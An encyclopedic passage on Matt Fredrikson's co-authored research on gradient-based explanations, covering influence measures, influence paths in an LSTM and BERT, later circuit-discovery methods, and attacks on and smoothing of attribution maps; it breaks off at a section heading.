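# Matt Fredrikson's work on influence-directed explanations and robust attributions for neural networks

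## What is a gradient-based explanation, and who did this work?

A neural network that classifies images turns a list of pixel values into a score for each possible label through millions of multiplications, too many for a person to follow. A gradient-based explanation uses derivatives to summarize that calculation. It gives each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a number that depends on how the output would change if the feature changed. For images, researchers usually display these numbers as a heat map laid over the picture. Such maps are popular in medical imaging, where a doctor may want to know whether a diagnosis is based on the lesion or on an irrelevant part of the scan. However, different methods of computing the numbers can give very different results for the same prediction.

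### The researchers and the papers

Matt Fredrikson is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the security and privacy of machine learning. OODA Loop's *the challenges of and defending against adversarial machine learning* (2023) credits him and his coauthors with illustrating model inversion, an attack that extracts information about a model's training data. He is also chief executive of Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security flaws. The company grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon, and he cofounded it with Zico Kolter, who is also on the faculty. Latent Space's June 2026 interview, *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, mentions both posts, and Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, confirms that he was chief executive as of October.

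Fredrikson co-wrote all four papers on explanation but is not the lead author of any. Anupam Datta, also at Carnegie Mellon when they appeared, is the only other person who co-wrote all four. In the first, *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) proposed a general measure of influence that also applies to neurons inside a network. They presented it at the IEEE International Test Conference. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) applied the measure to language in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, presented at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Zifan Wang led the other two papers. In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) studied attacks that change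 an explanation without changing the prediction. In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) offered a reason why networks trained to resist attack seem easier to explain. That paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2022.

### Gradients and class scores

The derivative of a function is its slope, the change in output per unit of change in input when the change is very small. A function of many inputs has one slope for each input, found by changing that input while holding the others fixed. The gradient is the list of these slopes. For q(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂², the gradient at the point (1, 2) is (3, 4), so a tiny increase in x₁ raises the output by three times as much, and a tiny increase in x₂ raises it by four times as much. The gradient can differ from point to point, and at (1, 0) it is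 (3, 0).

An image classifier is a function of the same kind with far more inputs. A color image 224 pixels wide and 224 high consists of 150,528 numbers, and the network maps them to one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. A final step, the softmax, often converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, without changing their order.

Most of the image networks in these papers use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This makes the whole network piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into many small regions and the network is a linear function within each. The gradient is therefore constant within a region but can jump at the border. Training software already computes gradients with respect to a network's weights, and it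 can compute the gradient with respect to the input in the same way, with one backward pass, so the simplest explanations take very little computation.

### One measure with two choices

Leino and colleagues start by noting that a request to "explain this network" is incomplete until someone chooses which behavior to explain and over which inputs.

The first choice is the quantity of interest, a differentiable function q of the input. It could be the score for "cat", or the "cat" score minus the "dog" score. This choice affects the explanation because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. A patch of fur that raises both scores equally has a large influence on the "cat" score but none on "cat" minus "dog". For language, Lu and colleagues use the score of the verb with the correct grammatical number minus the score of the verb with the wrong one ("run" minus "runs"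 after "boys").

The second choice is the distribution of interest D, a set of inputs with weights. It can contain one image, all images of cats, or a whole dataset. The influence of input feature i is then the expected gradient:

χᵢ(q, D) = E[∂q/∂xᵢ (X)], with X drawn from D.

For a finite set of equally weighted images, this is the average of the gradients. The gradients keep their signs, so positive and negative effects can cancel. If a pixel raises the "cat" score in half the images and lowers it as strongly in the other half, its influence over the set is zero, even though the network depends on it in every image. Pixels are prone to this because a cat's ear may fall anywhere in the frame, which is one reason Leino and colleagues also apply the formula to neurons inside the network.

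Three widely used explanation methods correspond to particular choices of D.

If D contains only the input x, the formula returns the gradient at x, which is the saliency map. If D consists of copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every feature, the result is SmoothGrad. In practice, a program draws a sample of these noisy copies and averages their gradients.

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline b as well, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. Here D is uniform on the straight line from b to x, so that the gradients come from a series of images fading in from black. The average gradient on that line is not yet Integrated Gradients. As Lu and colleagues spell out, one must also multiply it by the distance each feature has traveled:

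IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂q/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt.

For a linear function the slopes are the same everywhere, so every choice of D gives the same influence, which is the function's coefficients. Integrated Gradients can give a different number even for a linear function, because it multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. For q(x) = 3x, with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the saliency map and SmoothGrad both give 3, and Integrated Gradients gives 6.

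### A worked example

The function f(x) = min(x, 1) is a small ReLU network, since it equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1, so the slope is 1 below that point and 0 above it. This is an example of saturation, which is also common in larger networks. Once the evidence for a class is strong enough, more evidence doesn't raise the output. The example here uses the input x = 2 and the baseline 0.

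| Method | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Slope at x = 2 | 0 | How fast would the output change if x moved very slightly? |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | Probability that a noisy copy of x falls below 1 | about 0.16 | How steep is the function on average in the neighborhood of x? |
| Average gradient on the line | Share of the line from 0 to 2 that lies below 1 | 0.5 | How steep is the function on average between the baseline and x? |
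| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 × (2 − 0) | 1 | How much of the output's change from the baseline is due to x? |

All four results are correct. The saliency map's zero would mislead only a reader who took it to mean that x played no part in the output. In fact, f would have been 0 rather than 1 if x had stayed at its baseline. The zero therefore violates a requirement researchers call sensitivity, under which a feature must get a nonzero score if the input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the output differs too. Leino and colleagues note that their measure meets this requirement only when the distribution of interest takes the baseline into account, as the line does.

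SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients can avoid the zero, but their results depend on a setting that the user must choose. With σ = 0.5, SmoothGrad falls to about 0.02 because few noisy copies reach the sloping part; with σ = 2, it rises to about 0.31. Integrated Gradients depends on the baseline. If the line starts from 1.5 instead of 0, it stays in the flat part and the result is 0. The function and the input are the same in all these calculations, so a heat map is hard to interpret without its settings.

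### Influence, attribution and completeness

Researchers in the field loosely call the results of all these methods "attributions", as do the two papers led by Wang. Leino and colleagues distinguish influence, which is how sensitive the quantity of interest is to a feature, from attribution, which is how much of that quantity can be credited to the feature. By these definitions, the saliency map, SmoothGrad and the average gradient on the line measure influence, while Integrated Gradients measures attribution.

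The difference between influence and attribution is clearer with two inputs. Let f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), with the input at (3, 1) and the baseline at (0, 0). On the line from the baseline to the input, the sum x₁ + x₂ grows from 0 to 4 and stays below 1 for the first quarter of the way. Both features therefore have an average gradient of 0.25, so their influence is equal, as it should be because the function treats them identically. Their attributions are 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 and 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, because x₁ moved three times as far from its baseline as x₂ did.

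Those two shares add up to 1, the change in output from baseline to input. This property, that the attributions of all features sum to q(x) − q(b), is called completeness. Integrated Gradients always has it because of the chain rule. As one moves along the line from b to x, q changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of (xᵢ − bᵢ) times the slope for feature i. Adding up that rate along the whole line gives the total change in q, and adding up each feature's term gives that feature's attribution, so the attributions sum to the total change. Lu and colleagues rely on completeness in their language experiments, but their formula for it mistakenly sums the influences χ instead of the attributions. In the one-input example, the influence on the line is 0.5 while the output changes by 1, so the influence has to be multiplied by the distance traveled.

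Researchers have disagreed about whether an explanation should be complete. Kedar Dhamdhere, Mukund Sundararajan and Qiqi Yan argued in 2018 that measures of influence give unintuitive results in some cases. Leino and colleagues reply that this argument assumes completeness, and that there is no evident reason to require it of a measure of sensitivity. They add that even measures of credit are not always complete. Game theorists have two well-known indices of a voter's power, only one of which is complete, and the mathematician Philip Straffin showed that the choice between them should depend on how independently the voters decide.

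The reply holds for the examples above. A slope of zero at x = 2 is the right answer to a question about small changes, and no rule about totals applies to it. Completeness also guarantees only the sum of the shares, not how the change is divided among the inputs, so a rule that credited the whole change to x₁ and nothing to x₂ would be just as complete. The case for the division that Integrated Gradients makes rests on its straight path from a sensible baseline. Leino and colleagues object that the half-faded images on that path may look like nothing in the training data, and that a network's behavior on such inputs is unpredictable. They prefer distributions of interest made up of realistic inputs. They still expect influence and attribution to have complementary uses, and leave it to later work to find out which suits which task.

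### Adversarial examples, adversarial training and decision boundaries

An attacker can use the gradient that explains a prediction to change that prediction. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network predicts a different class. Suppose an attacker shifts each of the 150,528 numbers in an image by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score of the correct class. If the slopes have an average size of 0.01 and stay constant over that distance, the small effects add up and the score drops by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

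Adversarial training is the usual defense. For each training image, the software searches for the small change, within a fixed size limit, that most harms the prediction. It then adjusts the network's weights so that the altered image gets the correct label. Repeating this over the whole training set produces a robust model, one whose predictions mostly stay the same under changes up to that limit. The search adds a lot of computation to training, and the model's robustness is not always guaranteed, since a better attack may find a change that the search missed.

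The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the predicted class changes and the two highest scores tie. An adversarial example lies just across it, and the distance from an input to the boundary is the size of the smallest change that can alter the prediction. For a linear classifier with two classes, the boundary is flat and the gradient is perpendicular to it at every input. The saliency map, SmoothGrad and the average gradient in Integrated Gradients therefore all describe the same boundary, as Wang and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of many flat pieces at different angles. The gradient at an input reflects only the linear region around that input, and the nearest piece of the boundary may lie in another region, where the gradient is different.

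## Which neurons and paths inside a network drive its output?

Neurons deep in an image network can respond to a larger pattern, such as a wheel, wherever it appears in the image. Leino and colleagues use the average gradient to identify which of these neurons matter to the output.

### Influence at a layer

They cut the network at a chosen layer, which gives two functions. The first, h, turns the input x into the activations z = h(x), the numbers that the neurons at the cut put out. The second, g, turns those activations into the quantity of interest. The influence of neuron j is the average slope of g with respect to that neuron:

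χⱼ(q, D) = E[∂g/∂zⱼ (h(X))], with X drawn from D.

The distribution of interest D still consists of inputs, so the formula evaluates g only at activations that those inputs produce.

Leino and colleagues justify the formula with five axioms, three of which concern inputs:

- If the function is linear, an input's influence is its coefficient.
- If two functions have the same slope for an input everywhere in the distribution of interest, that input has the same influence on both.
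- The influence over a mixture of distributions is the weighted average of the influences over each.

Together, these axioms imply that influence must be the average gradient. If a distribution contains a single point, and q has slope 3 with respect to xᵢ there, then the linear function 3xᵢ has the same slope at that point. By the first axiom, the influence of xᵢ on the linear function is 3, and by the second, its influence on q must also be 3. Any distribution is a mixture of single points, so by the third axiom, the influence of xᵢ is the average of the slopes over the distribution.

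The proof is sound, but the first axiom excludes any measure that depends on how far a feature has moved from a baseline. Integrated Gradients fails this axiom because it can give 6 for the function 3x, whose slope is 3. The theorem therefore identifies the right measure for someone who already wants to measure sensitivity.

The other two axioms extend the result to neurons. A neuron's influence must not depend on how one divides the rest of the network, and a neuron that exactly reproduces an input must have the same influence as that input. The paper states that these two axioms alone determine the formula, but its proof also needs the result for inputs, because a measure that assigned zero influence to everything would satisfy both axioms.

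### Tests on an image classifier

The experiments used VGG16, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For five randomly chosen classes, Leino and colleagues switched off neurons in the first fully connected layer, starting with the most influential, and recorded how fast the class score fell. They ranked the neurons once for each image and once by average influence over the class. The class ranking worked nearly as well as the image rankings, so the same neurons mattered in most images of a class. When they ranked pixels with Integrated Gradients instead, the class ranking did noticeably worse. This supports the choice of neurons over pixels, but it can't show that influence is a better measure than Integrated Gradients, because they used one to rank neurons and the other to rank pixels.

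In a second test, the researchers checked whether a few units are enough to recognize a class. For each class, they kept the units with the strongest positive and strongest negative influence and set the rest of the layer's 4,096 units to zero. They call the result an "expert" and use it only to separate that class from all others. The table gives recall, the share of the class's images that a model recognizes.

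| Class | Full network | Expert chosen by influence | Expert chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | .14 | .71 | .21 |
| Bonnet | .62 | .92 | .77 |
| Park bench | .52 | .71 | .63 |
| Sloth bear | .36 | .75 | .44 |
| Pelican | .65 | .95 | .79 |

The best experts kept less than a quarter of the units, and as few as 1% of the units could match the full network. Experts built from the most active units needed at least half the layer to match it. A unit can be very active on pictures of pelicans without affecting the "pelican" score.

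The gains in recall are probably somewhat overstated. Leino and colleagues tried many combinations of positive and negative units and reported the one with the best recall, and they do not describe using a separate set of images to choose it. An expert also has a built-in advantage, because removing most of the layer removes much of the support for competing classes. Every model had a precision of 1.0, meaning that it accepted no images from other classes. Comparing influence-based experts with activation-based ones is more informative than comparing them with the full network, because both kinds of expert were chosen by a search.

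Using the difference between two class scores as the quantity of interest gives a comparative explanation. For a picture of a sports car, the two units with the most influence on the "sports car" score responded to the wheel and the side of the car, which many cars share. For the "sports car" score minus the "convertible" score, the most influential unit responded to the hard top. This result is sensible, but the evidence is a handful of pictures.

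### The dispute over conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed a rival measure called conductance. It extends Integrated Gradients to neurons by counting the part of the output's change that passes through each one. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that it equals

Cond(zⱼ) = ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂zⱼ) × (dzⱼ/dt) dt,

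where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The first factor is the slope that influence averages. The second is the rate at which the neuron's own activation changes along the way. Because of this second factor, the conductances of all neurons in a layer add up to the change in the output, which is the completeness property.

For example, let g = z₁ + 5z₂, and suppose z₁ rises from 0 to 2 between the baseline and the input while z₂ stays constant. The influences of z₁ and z₂ are 1 and 5, and their conductances are 2 and 0. The output rises by 2, all because of z₁. The influence of 5 still correctly describes how the output would respond if z₂ did change.

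Conductance and influence can differ in sign. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a network that takes an input x and returns the value of its only hidden neuron, −x. When x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The neuron's conductance is −1 but its influence is +1, which they call highly undesirable. But +1 is the right slope, because raising the neuron's activation would raise the output. The output fell here because the activation fell. Leino and colleagues see no reason to demand completeness of a measure of sensitivity, and that reply also applies here.

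The experiments are harder to answer. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters, groups of neurons that detect one pattern across the whole image, and compared each filter's score with the resulting drop in the output. Over 100 ImageNet images, the correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.49 for influence. In a network that classifies the sentiment of reviews, it was 0.88 and −0.43. Removing a filter changes its activation a lot, so this test favors measures that take distance into account. The product of gradient and activation scored even higher, at 0.92 and 0.99, which Dhamdhere and colleagues attributed to the test itself. But conductance also did better than influence in a test without removals, in which they trained a simple classifier on each method's 20 highest-ranked filters. The classifier was 88% accurate with the filters chosen by conductance and 73% accurate with those chosen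 by influence.

Leino and colleagues' tests also set units to zero, which by their distinction tests credit rather than sensitivity. They did not try conductance in those tests. Their reply justifies influence as a measure of sensitivity but doesn't establish that influence is the best way to choose which neurons to keep.

### Influence paths in a language model

A neuron's score also doesn't show how information reached it or where that information went next. Lu and colleagues trace this with influence paths. They treat the network as a graph in which each node is a neuron or group of neurons, and edges connect each node to the nodes that use its output. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to an input is a sum over all paths between them, and each path contributes the product of the derivatives along its edges.

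Suppose an input reaches the output through two nodes. The slopes are 2 and 3 along the path through the first node, and −1 and 4 along the path through the second. The paths contribute 2 × 3 = 6 and −1 × 4 = −4, so the total is 2. The total alone does not show that the paths have opposite effects. For a distribution of interest, one averages each path's product over the inputs, and the averages still add up to the total influence.

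Lu and colleagues studied a language model with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia articles. It was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads one word at a time and carries a list of numbers, the cell state, from each word to the next. At each word, the LSTM computes candidate values to add to the cell state. Multipliers between 0 and 1, called gates, control how much it adds, keeps and outputs.

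The task was subject-verb agreement. After "The boys behind the tree", the model should give "run" a higher score than "runs", even though the nearest noun, "tree", is singular. The model represents each word as a vector, called its embedding. To isolate grammatical number, the researchers used the midpoint between the embeddings of "boy" and "boys" as a number-neutral version of the noun. They averaged gradients along the line from the neutral sentence to the real one and multiplied by the difference between the two, as in Integrated Gradients. The result is the attribution due to the subject's number alone, provided that the midpoint, which corresponds to no English word, is neutral.

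The path that stood out runs from the subject through the first layer's candidate values and cell state to the second layer's candidate values. It then stays in the second layer's cell state from word to word until the model predicts the verb. The table gives this path's share of all positive attribution.

| Between subject and verb | Number of paths | Share, singular subject | Share, plural subject |
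|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | .47 | .33 |
| Prepositional phrase | 6,946 | .10 | .05 |
| Prepositional phrase and adverb | 41,561 | .07 | .03 |

A share of .03 is over a thousand times what the path would get if all 41,561 paths shared the attribution equally. On average, this path carries the most positive attribution. Lu and colleagues say it does so consistently, but in the longer sentences with plural subjects, a randomly drawn path had at least as much attribution about 7% to 9% of the time.

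Within this path, neurons 125 and 337 had more attribution than nearly all the other units in the second layer. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had already found the same two neurons in the same model by switching units off and measuring the drop in accuracy. The agreement between two such different methods is the best evidence that the path analysis finds something real. But Lakretz and colleagues assigned one neuron to singular subjects and the other to plural ones, and thought both specialized in long-distance agreement. Lu and colleagues found that both neurons mattered for either number, even when the verb directly followed the subject. They suggest that setting a unit to zero may not make it neutral, which could explain the difference.

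The grammatical number of an intervening noun such as "tree" takes the same kind of path as the subject's. If it differs from the subject's number, it favors the wrong verb, usually less strongly than the subject favors the right one. If it matches, it favors the right verb, although grammatically it should have no effect. The subject's path keeps its share of the positive attribution in both cases, so errors seem to occur when the intervening noun's influence outweighs the subject's.

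### Does one path account for most of the agreement?

Lu and colleagues tested the paths by fixing parts of the network at their average values and measuring accuracy again. Guessing would give an accuracy of .50.

| Parts left to run normally | Prepositional phrase | Prepositional phrase and adverb |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | .87 | .96 |
| Only the subject's main path | .70 | .69 |
| Everything except the subject's main path | .51 | .55 |
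| Everything except the intervening noun's main path | .93 | .99 |

They conclude that the main paths account for "most" of the model's handling of agreement. The first column gives this modest support. The whole model beats guessing by .37 and the subject's path alone beats it by .20, or 54% of the whole model's gain. But in the longer sentences, the path alone recovers only .19 of .46, or 41%. The path's share of positive attribution is .03 to .10, far from a majority in either case.

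The drop to .51 without the path is weaker support than it appears, because the intervention fixes the candidate values at the subject's position in both layers, which blocks every path that runs through them. The figures show that information about the subject's number has to pass through those values, but not that most of it then follows a single path.

Blocking the intervening noun's path raised accuracy from .74 to .94 when a plural noun followed a singular subject, and from .80 to .92 in the reverse case. This confirms that the path causes errors. It also complicates the paper's broader conclusion that the LSTM has general knowledge of agreement rather than a set of statistical shortcuts. The same mechanism works across several sentence types, but it responds to nouns that are irrelevant to the grammatical rule.

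### From paths to patterns in BERT

The number of paths grows exponentially with sentence length, which Lu and colleagues identify as a problem for their method. The problem is worse in transformers, the networks behind today's language models, where attention heads move information directly between word positions. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) worked on it in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, which Fredrikson did not co-author. For a sentence of ten words or more, they count at least a million paths between the words' representations in successive layers of BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, and at least 100 billion once attention heads are included.

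They solve this by working with patterns, which are lists of nodes. A pattern's influence is the sum over all paths that pass through its nodes in order. The search starts with only the input word and the output, then goes through the layers in turn, adding the node that leaves the pattern with the most influence. This greedy search can miss the best pattern, because a node that looks weak early on might lead to a strong route. In a test on 100 words, though, the patterns it found had more influence than nearly all of 1,000 random alternatives for each.

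When the researchers kept only the nodes in these patterns and set the others to zero, BERT still chose the right verb in 96% to 100% of the agreement sentences. It did so in 88% to 93% with nodes chosen by conductance, and in 50% to 71% with nodes chosen by internal influence. Datta's group, using its own type of test, thus also found in this later paper that conductance was better than internal influence for selecting nodes. Lu and colleagues explain in the BERT paper that a pattern with one internal node reduces to conductance, since the chain rule includes the neuron's response to the input.

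The finer patterns also specify an attention head or a skip connection, which copies a word's representation to the next layer, at each step. They were much less accurate, at 56% to 70%. About three quarters of the added nodes were skip connections, which don't appear in maps of attention alone.

### Later circuit discovery

Researchers now usually look for circuits, small parts of a network responsible for a particular behavior. The standard test, activation patching, replaces one component's activation with its value on a contrasting sentence and measures the change in the output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that this test requires a separate run of the model for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each component's gradient by the difference between its activations on the two sentences.

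Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced a popular version in 2024, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which scores the edges of the network. It averages gradients along the line between the two sentences because, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes, a single gradient can miss an important edge where the function is flat. The set-up for subject-verb agreement closely resembles the one for influence paths. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses the score for "are" minus the score for "is", and contrasts "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet". The influence-path method started from the midpoint between the two nouns, while EAP-IG goes all the way from one to the other.

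Scoring edges instead of paths greatly reduces the number of scores needed. A network with ten layers of ten nodes, each connected to every node in the next layer, has ten billion paths from the first layer to the last but only 900 edges. However, a list of strong edges does not show which of them work together as one path.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) replaces the product used in EAP-IG with conductance, and proves that conductance satisfies an ordering condition that the product violates. EAP-IG multiplies the average slope by the total change in activation, while conductance multiplies the slope by the change at each step and sums the results. Suppose a neuron's activation stays constant over the first half of the line, where the slope is 2, and rises by 1 over the second half, where the slope is 0. The EAP-IG product is 1, but the conductance is 0.

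In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that conductance is arguably the most principled way to apply Integrated Gradients inside a network, and they believe Hanna and colleagues reached a nearly identical method independently. The 2026 paper cites Dhamdhere and colleagues but not Leino and colleagues or the paper on influence paths, so its resemblance to the Carnegie Mellon work is not evidence that it derives from that work.

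Other researchers have changed the gradient itself, which becomes noisy in deep networks. In *RelP* (2025), Jafari, Eberle and colleagues introduced relevance patching, which treats the nonlinear parts of the network as constants during the backward pass. They compared its estimates with the results of real activation patching on sentences where a model must work out who receives an object. For one type of layer in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956, against 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. Using the same technique, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons account for nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's agreement behavior. Their sentences came from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which reports that the circuits for agreement across a prepositional phrase and across a relative clause share over 85% of their components. The LSTM's main path was similarly stable across sentence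 types.

ThePythia-1B study by Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, is the closest to the LSTM study. In this transformer with about a billion parameters, they found an agreement circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons process the subject's number, the head carries it to the verb's position, and eight neurons there affect the choice of verb. They treated gradient scores as hypotheses and tested them by intervention, and they reported separately two effects that the LSTM paper combined under the word "most". Fixing the circuit's activations at their average values removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing them with activations from a sentence with the opposite number produced 83% of the shift caused by changing the subject itself.

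Those tests used sentences that were not used to choose the circuit, and the results were similar on natural sentences from Wikipedia (73% and 82%). But Yao and colleagues picked some of the neurons by hand, and they say that the circuit is not the complete mechanism. The circuit also changes during training. The model had learned agreement within the first 2% of its training steps, but at that point it relied mainly on two other attention heads.

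## Can an explanation be manipulated, and does smoothing protect it?

All the scores described so far come from gradients, and a slight change to the input can alter the gradients without altering the prediction. If a doctor uses a heat map to decide where to take a biopsy, an attacker who can edit the scan could move the highlighted area without changing the model's diagnosis.

### Attribution attacks

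Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced attribution attacks, in which the attacker looks for a small change to an image that makes its explanation as different as possible from the original. No pixel may change by more than a fixed limit, and the predicted class must stay the same. Ghorbani and colleagues took 300 small steps, each in a direction that increased the difference, and kept the most successful image that still had the original label. Their top-k attack lowers the scores of the k pixels that mattered most. The mass-center attack moves the center of the heat map as far as it can, and the targeted attack concentrates the scores in a region the attacker chooses.

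*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can alter an image so that its explanation matches almost any heat map. The method minimizes the distance between the image's explanation and a target map, plus a penalty for changes in the network's outputs. Dombrowski and colleagues gave a picture of a dog the heat map of a cat, and made another map spell out the words "this explanation was manipulated". They tried 100 images for each of six explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the outputs was about 0.001.

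Both attacks need the derivative of the gradient, which is zero inside each linear region of a ReLU network. The attackers therefore replace every ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, while they search for the altered image, then use that image against the original network.

### Why the gradient can change abruptly

The function max(x₁, x₂) is a small ReLU network, since it equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (1.01, 1) its output is 1.01 and its gradient is (1, 0). At (1, 1.01) the output is still 1.01, but the gradient is (0, 1), so a tiny change in the input has shifted all the importance from x₁ to x₂. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that in large networks too, a small step across the border between two linear regions can change the gradient abruptly while barely changing the prediction.

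Dombrowski and colleagues describe this geometrically. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker can move the input along the surface, keeping the output fixed, until the surface bends and the gradient turns with it. For max(x₁, x₂), the inputs with output 1.01 form a line with a right-angled corner at (1.01, 1.01), where the gradient turns by 90 degrees. For softplus networks, they proved that the change in the gradient's direction is at most the greatest curvature times the distance traveled along the surface. A rounder softplus curve lowers the limit on the curvature, so they proposed computing explanations on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU.

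### Does the model's Lipschitz constant limit the change?

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all pairs of inputs, where ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between them. For a smooth function of one variable, it is the steepest slope. Wang and colleagues use the same idea in the 2020 paper to define attribution robustness. An explanation g is robust with constant λ within a distance δ of x if

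‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖ for every x′ within that distance.

A small λ means that the explanation changes slowly.

In Theorem 1, they state that a saliency map's λ is at most proportional to the model's Lipschitz constant L near x. If that were true, any model whose output changes slowly would also have explanations that change slowly.

The proof starts correctly. No gradient near x is longer than L, so two gradients differ by at most 2L. Dividing by the distance between the inputs gives λ ≤ 2L/‖x − x\*‖, where x\* is the nearby point that maximizes the ratio of the change in gradient to the change in input. The theorem then drops the distance as if it were a constant, but x\* depends on the function and can be arbitrarily close to x, so the bound can be arbitrarily large.

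The function sin(kx)/k shows that the theorem is false as stated. Its slope is cos(kx), so its Lipschitz constant is 1 for every k, but the slope can change at a rate of k. With k = 1,000, the output stays between −0.001 and 0.001, while the slope goes from 1 to −1 over a distance of about 0.003. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of Wang and colleagues' paper, all the reviewers found the theory sound.

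The proof establishes that the gradient changes by at most 2L, which still allows it to reverse completely. How fast the gradient changes depends on the model's second derivatives, and a later theorem in the 2020 paper accounts for this. For a one-layer network, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) show in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* that the saliency map can change no faster than the activation function's greatest curvature times the squared length of the weight vector.

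### SmoothGrad is the gradient of a blurred model

Averaging a model's output over noisy copies of each input x gives a blurred model. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so the gradient of the blurred model is exactly the SmoothGrad explanation of the original one. Dombrowski and colleagues had proved a link between SmoothGrad and softplus for a one-layer network, and Wang and colleagues extended the idea of smoothing to networks of any depth.

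For the function min(x, 1) from the earlier example, blurring with σ = 1 replaces the sudden drop in slope at x = 1 with a gradual decline, from 0.84 at x = 0 to 0.50 at x = 1 and 0.16 at x = 2. The slope never changes faster than 0.4 per unit of x.

For any model whose output is at most F in absolute value, Wang and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad has

λ ≤ 2F/σ².

The proof writes the second derivatives of the blurred model as an average of the original outputs, with weights that depend only on the noise, so the kinks of the original network don't matter. With F = 1, the bound is 200 for σ = 0.1 and 50 for σ = 0.2, so doubling the noise divides the bound by four.

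This bound is correct but too loose to guarantee anything in the paper's ImageNet experiments. The experiments used a σ of 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the weakest attack could change each of an image's 150,528 pixel values by 2/255, for a total distance of up to 3.0. For a model that outputs a probability, the bound allows the explanation to change by about 150. But with this much noise, a SmoothGrad vector can't be longer than about 4, so two of them can't differ by more than about 8.

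Proposition 2 of the paper states that when σ > √(δF/L), the upper bound for SmoothGrad is lower than the one for the saliency map. SmoothGrad can still be less robust. Let f(x) equal x between −1 and 1 and stay flat outside that range. Within 0.25 of x = 0.5, the slope is 1 everywhere, so the saliency map doesn't change. SmoothGrad with σ = 1, which satisfies the condition, falls from 0.67 to 0.56 as x rises from 0.25 to 0.75, because more of the noisy copies land on the flat parts.

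Wang and colleagues also propose Uniform Gradient, which draws the noise evenly from a fixed-size region around the input instead of from a Gaussian distribution.

### Training a model to have smoother gradients

Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR) changes the model rather than the explanation. When the input moves by a small step, the gradient changes by approximately the input Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input) times that step. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue, ignoring signs, is therefore the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, so SSR adds a penalty on it to the training loss.

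The class scores of a ReLU network have no second derivatives inside a linear region. The training loss does, because it includes the softmax, which is curved. Wang and colleagues use a formula by Sahil Singla and others for the Hessian of the loss:

H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ.

Each column of W is the gradient of one class score, and p is the list of predicted probabilities. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, H is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. The factor in brackets can be written as MMᵀ, so H = BBᵀ, where B = WM. BᵀB has the same nonzero eigenvalues as H but is only 10 × 10. Each training step adds the largest eigenvalue of this smaller matrix, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the loss.

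The formula leaves out the borders between linear regions, where the abrupt changes occur. Training can also reduce the penalty without changing the gradients of the class scores. With two classes, the eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖w₁ − w₂‖², where p is the predicted probability of one class and w₁ and w₂ are the gradients of the two scores. If p rises from .50 to .99, the penalty falls by a factor of 25. So only experiments can show whether SSR makes explanations more robust.

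### The experiments

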